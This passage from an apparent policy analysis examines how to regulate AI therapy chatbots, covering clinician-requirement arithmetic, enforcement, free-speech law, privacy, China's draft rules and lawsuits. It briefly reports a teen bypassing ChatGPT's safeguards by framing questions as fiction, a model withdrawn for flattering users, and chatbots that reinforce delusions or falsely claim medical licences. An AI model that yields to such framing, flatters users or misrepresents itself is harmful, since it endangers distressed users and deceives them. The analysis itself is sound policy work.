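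The trials give a rough idea of b. In Kuta's pilot, people who talked to ChatGPT improved by about 2.5 points more on the PHQ-9 than people who did nothing. Fifty-five times that is about 137 points, but PHQ-9 scores only go up to 27. At these values, no improvement in ordinary symptoms could justify the universal requirement, so it would have to prevent something much worse, such as hospital stays or deaths. Suppose it prevented one hospital stay for every ten at-risk users it caught. Then 550 people would lose their benefit for each stay prevented, compared with about 28 if the requirement covered only flagged users. Someone could reasonably accept the requirement for flagged users and still reject the universal one.

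The answer depends most on the share of users at risk. The table shows how many times larger than b the harm avoided has to be.

| Share at risk | Clinician for everyone | Clinician for flagged users only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 555 | 28 |
| 1% | 55 | 2.75 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.25 |

Even a universal requirement can be justified at 10%, as in a psychiatric clinic, if it prevents a moderate amount of harm, but it is very hard to defend at 0.1%.

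If half of the at-risk users whom the requirement catches switch to an unrestricted chatbot that is equally bad for them, the requirement protects 450 people instead of 900, and both thresholds double, to 110 and 5.5 at a 1% risk. The thresholds rise further if the other chatbot is worse, as many companion chatbots are.

But safe users can switch too, and may lose almost nothing if ChatGPT helps them about as much as the restricted app. If half of the safe users who gave up switched instead, the benefit lost would also halve and the thresholds would return to 55 and 2.75. A rule that covers only some chatbots therefore takes away little help, partly because it is easy to get around. A rule that covered every chatbot would protect more people at risk, but it would also take away far more help.

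The calculation so far understates the value of clinicians in one respect, because it leaves out any help they give to the users they admit. In the trials of internet therapy, guided patients scored 0.8 points better on the PHQ-9 at the end of treatment than unguided patients. If every user who got through a universal requirement gained that much, the threshold would fall from 55 to about 37. If the requirement deterred fewer than about 24% of safe users, the extra benefit to the rest would outweigh the loss even if the requirement prevented no harm. These estimates apply only if users have regular contact with a clinician, which a prescription alone doesn't guarantee.

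An average also doesn't show who loses the help. Suppose a requirement deters 30% of insured users and 80% of uninsured ones, and each deterred uninsured user loses twice as much because they have fewer other sources of help. The average uninsured user would then lose more than five times as much as the average insured user. Free assessments, which the company could pay for as a condition of selling the product, would narrow that gap if clinicians were available to carry them out.

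## Enforcing the requirement

The developer is the obvious party to apply a clinician requirement, because it can see what users type and controls who can open an account. Legislators could also put duties on app stores, payment companies, clinicians or users.

| Who applies the rule | What they can control | What they can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Accounts, screening questions and the chatbot's replies | Copies of a model that people run on their own computers |
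| App store | Downloads of named apps | Websites, and conversations inside an app |
| Payment company | Subscriptions | Free products |
| Clinician | Prescriptions, and their own use of AI with patients | People who never see a clinician |
| User | Whether to answer honestly | Whether they can recognise their own mania or delusion |

Payment companies can pressure businesses that depend on them to change. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub, and within days the site removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders. But ChatGPT has a free version, so cutting off payments would not affect most of its users.

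Clinicians are the easiest to discipline, because a licensing board can revoke their licences, but most of the AI conversations that worry legislators do not involve a clinician. Penalising users would be a mistake, since fear of a fine would give a suicidal person another reason to keep quiet.

### General assistants, foreign services and home computers

An app store can remove an unapproved depression app, but it can't sensibly remove ChatGPT because some people use it as a therapist. The developer would have to identify therapy-like use, and users can disguise that use. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that he got past its safeguards by saying his questions were for a story.

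For general assistants, regulating how the chatbot responds to a crisis is more practical than requiring a prescription, because nobody has to decide whether a conversation about a divorce was therapy.

Requirements are harder to enforce against foreign companies, but it can be done. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million, partly for failing to check users' ages. In January of that year it also questioned the Chinese company DeepSeek about personal data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores. These methods work on a company that wants customers in the country, but a small developer with a website and no local assets could ignore them.

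A single state has even less reach, because a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Chicago appear to be in Indiana. When Britain began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, Proton VPN reported that British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400%.

Rules on companies don't cover a model that someone has downloaded and runs offline. Nobody else sees the conversation, so nobody can screen the user or notice a crisis. Legislators could ban publishing such models, but that would restrict every other use of them to reach what is probably a small number of distressed people. The gap would still matter for some of those people. For example, a man who believes that his doctors are spying on him has an unusually strong reason to want a chatbot that nobody monitors.

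### What regulators have done so far

IDFPR (2025), the Illinois department that licenses professionals, announced that it would have authority to investigate all suspected violations of the state's AI therapy law. No fine or court case under that law was publicly known by 6 December 2026, 16 months after it took effect. In Nevada, Moen notes, the public health division is responsible for enforcement. It is less clear whether the division has used its power.

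Illinois relies on complaints to enforce its ban on AI therapy, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, an online news summary. Complaints are a reasonable way to find misleading advertisements, which rivals and therapists can see, but a poor way to find violations in private conversations. Users who like the chatbot won't complain, and they may include people with growing delusions.

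The law has had some effect without fines. Particle.news reports that Ash blocked users in Illinois while its maker waited for the requirements to become clearer. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that Ash was showing people there a message about "misguided legislation" that urged them to contact their legislators. Another app, Earkick, had stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor and described it as a tool for self-care. General assistants stayed available to everyone in the state.

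On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania asked a state court to stop Character.AI's chatbots from practising medicine without a licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on the state's Medical Practice Act, which allows such an order without proof that anyone came to harm. The state therefore doesn't have to prove causation, which is what makes suits about deaths so difficult. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration is also seeking a preliminary injunction and has set up a web page where people can report chatbots.

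AP's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026) points out that the case could force a court to decide whether software can practise medicine or only repeats material from the internet. Users have created more than 18 million characters on the service, according to the complaint as summarised in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026). At one minute per character, it would take about 150 people a year to review them all, so the company would have to filter the chatbots' replies instead. That seems feasible here because a claim to hold a medical licence is much easier to spot than a delusion.

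Kentucky has also sued Character.AI, but under its consumer protection law, over harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026).

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. This was an inquiry, and the FTC did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. A closer precedent is its case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC could use the same reasoning against a company selling an untested "AI therapist", but not against a company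 that makes no such claims about its general assistant.

### Talk therapy as speech

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and a therapy chatbot produces almost only words. The most important recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), which did not involve AI. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who only talks with her clients. A 2019 state law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but expressly let them offer acceptance and support. Chiles argued that the law violated her right to free speech.

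Two lower courts had treated the law as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, and applied a lenient test. The Supreme Court reversed them by eight votes to one on 31 March 2026. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that a counsellor who only talks is speaking, even if the state calls the talk a "treatment". The law also let her express one view but not the opposite one, and courts distrust that kind of restriction on speech most.

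Colorado answered that states have long regulated substandard care. Gorsuch replied that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications, not their opinions. Malpractice law is different too, because a patient must prove that the professional's breach of duty caused an injury. The Court told the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny instead of striking the law down itself. Under that standard, a state must show that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

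A rule that a clinician must supervise therapy chatbots could be upheld under this reasoning, because it would apply whatever advice the chatbot gave and resembles a rule about qualifications. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law about the content of therapy that favored no viewpoint would raise a "different and more difficult question". She thought such laws might not carry the danger of censorship that calls for the strictest test.

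But states have lost their simplest defence, that therapy is treatment and therefore not speech. Colorado also conceded that unlicensed life coaches could lawfully give the advice it had forbidden Chiles to give. A state that lets any human offer sympathetic conversation but requires a clinician for software would have to justify the difference. It could cite the evidence that some chatbots reinforce delusions and the number of people one product can reach.

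Rules about what a chatbot may say to a suicidal user are open to challenge on free-speech grounds. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court ruled in the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse who had urged people he met online to kill themselves. It struck down the parts of the state's law that prohibited encouraging or advising suicide, but upheld the part that prohibited assisting it. On that reasoning, a state could probably punish a company whose chatbot supplied a suicide method, but might struggle to punish one whose chatbot agreed with a user that life was hopeless.

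Companies are already trying to extend *Chiles*. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes two examples. RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, has cited the ruling against a New York law on pricing algorithms. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued over a Colorado law on discrimination by AI. Colorado repealed the disputed provisions in May, before any ruling. Graves and his co-authors think courts may yet limit *Chiles* to its facts.

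### Is a chatbot's output speech?

*Chiles* concerned a human speaker. The main ruling on chatbots comes from Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Character.AI's owner argued that free-speech law barred the claims and compared its characters to those in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

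In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects such as missing age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in it.

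FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* presents a free-speech group's opposing view that people use AI to express themselves as they would any other tool. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a warning that, without free-speech protection, a government could dictate what chatbots may say on political questions. This concern is serious and extends to mental health, since a legislature hostile to gay people could require chatbots to tell a gay teenager that he was ill. But protecting users from that doesn't require treating a missing age check as speech.

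The parties settled before the judge ruled on a full record. In October 2026, OpenAI was still facing arguments over the same free speech defence in a suit by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The table gives a rough estimate of how different rules would fare in court, since judges have not decided most of these questions.

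| Rule | Risk of losing in court | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company may not falsely claim that its chatbot is a licensed therapist | Low | Free-speech law gives little protection to false commercial claims |
| A chatbot must say that it is an AI | Low | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial |
| A company must check users' ages | Moderate | Courts have ruled both ways on similar laws |
| A clinician must supervise therapy by chatbot | Moderate to high | The rule takes no side, but it depends on what the conversation is about |
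| A chatbot may not express a particular view about a user's identity | Very high | This is close to the law in *Chiles* |

A rule on claims is therefore the most likely to survive a court challenge, though it doesn't cover most of the risky conversations. Pennsylvania's suit falls between the two kinds of rule, because the false claims appear in the chatbots' conversations. Character.AI could argue that users know the characters are fictional. That argument is reasonable for a wizard but weaker for a "psychiatrist" who tells a distressed person that she is licensed in Pennsylvania.

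### Attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the override as applying to laws on AI development. If the final bill kept that limit, Illinois could argue that its law survives because it regulates who may offer therapy rather than how developers build models.

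That month, the White House offered to support federal online safety laws and age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. A Senate draft in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

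Congress had passed none of these by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard is possible. Until Congress decides, companies have some reason to delay expensive compliance with a state rule that might soon disappear.

### What checking a user's risk would reveal

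Age is the easiest feature to check. From January 2027, a California law will require phone and computer operating systems to ask for a user's age at set-up and pass only an age bracket to apps. Apps therefore learn very little about the user, but a child can be put in the wrong bracket if someone enters the wrong age. Identity documents are more reliable, but storing them is riskier. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained the identity photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor, many of them sent by people disputing a decision about their age.

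Courts have split over age checks. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites. That December a federal judge temporarily blocked another Texas law that would have required them before any app download, according to JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026) reports that a court also blocked Virginia's law on social media. But two weeks later an appeals court declined to find California's age-estimation rule unconstitutional on its face, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). An age check for sexual role play with an AI companion is probably easier to defend than one for every conversation with a general assistant.

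Checking for psychosis or bipolar disorder would be much more intrusive. A company could ask for health records, but the United States has no single national record, and the federal health privacy law that binds clinics and insurers doesn't cover most consumer apps. A clinic could instead send a code showing only that the user was approved. But if only people with a contraindicating diagnosis needed approval, having a code would reveal that a user had such a diagnosis. Preventing this would mean requiring a code from every user, which would take millions of appointments.

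Mental health companies have also misused what patients told them. Cerebral, whose software was good at finding crisis messages, agreed in 2024 to pay more than $7 million to settle FTC charges. The FTC said Cerebral had passed sensitive data about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as TikTok and Snapchat.

Scanning conversations doesn't require users to provide identity documents or health records, but software has to read everything they write. A company that stores the results creates a new psychiatric record, which may not stay private. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. A label such as "possible mania" in a company's files could be disclosed in a custody dispute, even if the software was wrong.

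People who know that companies label users by risk will hide their symptoms, and those with the most to lose will hide them most carefully. A law could reduce this incentive by forbidding companies to share the labels or use them for advertising, and by requiring companies to delete them soon after any crisis has passed. Keeping health records makes sense only for products sold as treatment, where a clinic already holds them. For general assistants, scanning for immediate danger is easier to justify than building a file on each user's mental health.

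### China's rules for human-like AI

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally. The draft places the duties on the provider and doesn't require a prescription, though the final version may differ.

If a user explicitly mentions suicide or self-harm, the provider must have a person take over the conversation and must notify a guardian or emergency contact. Minors need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and the provider must try to recognise minors even when they haven't given their age. After two hours, users get a reminder to take a break. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users need a security assessment, and app stores must check that they have one.

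The draft therefore combines a conduct test with a user test, and uses app stores to enforce them. The human takeover goes well beyond the phone number that most American companion laws require. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each takeover lasted 15 minutes, handling them all would require 7,500 full-time staff, not counting false alarms.

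China also has an advantage in that online services there must generally tie accounts to a real identity. Few democracies would want such a rule, because it helps the state find its critics as well as people in danger. An American legislature could copy the duty to bring in a person without copying the identity rule, but companies would then sometimes have no one they could contact.

### Lawsuits as an alternative

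Under civil liability, a company can offer its chatbot without a clinician but may have to pay damages if the chatbot causes harm. Nobody has to decide in advance which users are at risk or whether the product counts as therapy. Because a plaintiff must prove an injury, liability also fits the reasoning in *Chiles* better than a fine for prohibited statements.

As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen. Garcia sued in October 2024, agreed to settle in January 2026 and permanently ended the case in October 2026. Three other family suits against Character.AI ended the same month. Most of the families were part of one large settlement. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the court's docket, so other developers can't learn from it what a court would have required of them.

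The threat of damages also does little to deter a company that has no money to pay them, and Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits, but a state can generally continue an action to protect public safety, which Pennsylvania's might be.

The suits against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it. A chatbot that recommends help many times can still say something dangerous in between. But the defence shows how hard it is to prove cause in a single case when the person was already ill.

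Other suits bear more directly on clinical oversight. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit claiming that the assistant broke California law by giving a man advice on mental health treatment. If that claim succeeded, a general assistant could face something like a licensing rule without a new law.

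States are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in June 2026, and at least six more states followed on 14 October. Moen found no rulings in those cases.

Companies have added safeguards since the suits began, but the suits were not the only pressure on them.

| Change | Timing | Can it be tied to litigation? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much | April 2025 | No. It followed users' complaints and came before the Raine suit |
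| Character.AI announced stronger protections for minors and a reminder after an hour's use | October 2024, on the day Garcia's suit became public | Partly. The company said it had been working on safety for months |
| OpenAI promised parental controls, then introduced them a month later | August and September 2025 | Probably. The promise came on the day the Raines sued |
| Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s | November 2025 | Partly. The company also cited regulators' questions, and California had just passed a law |

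The timing of the parental controls is the best evidence that lawsuits change products faster than regulators do. OpenAI introduced them five weeks after the Raines sued, and more than a month before the FDA asked its advisers about therapy chatbots. But a company under threat of a lawsuit chooses its own remedy, and it tends to choose one that is cheap to build. None of the four changes gave a clinician responsibility for a user's care.
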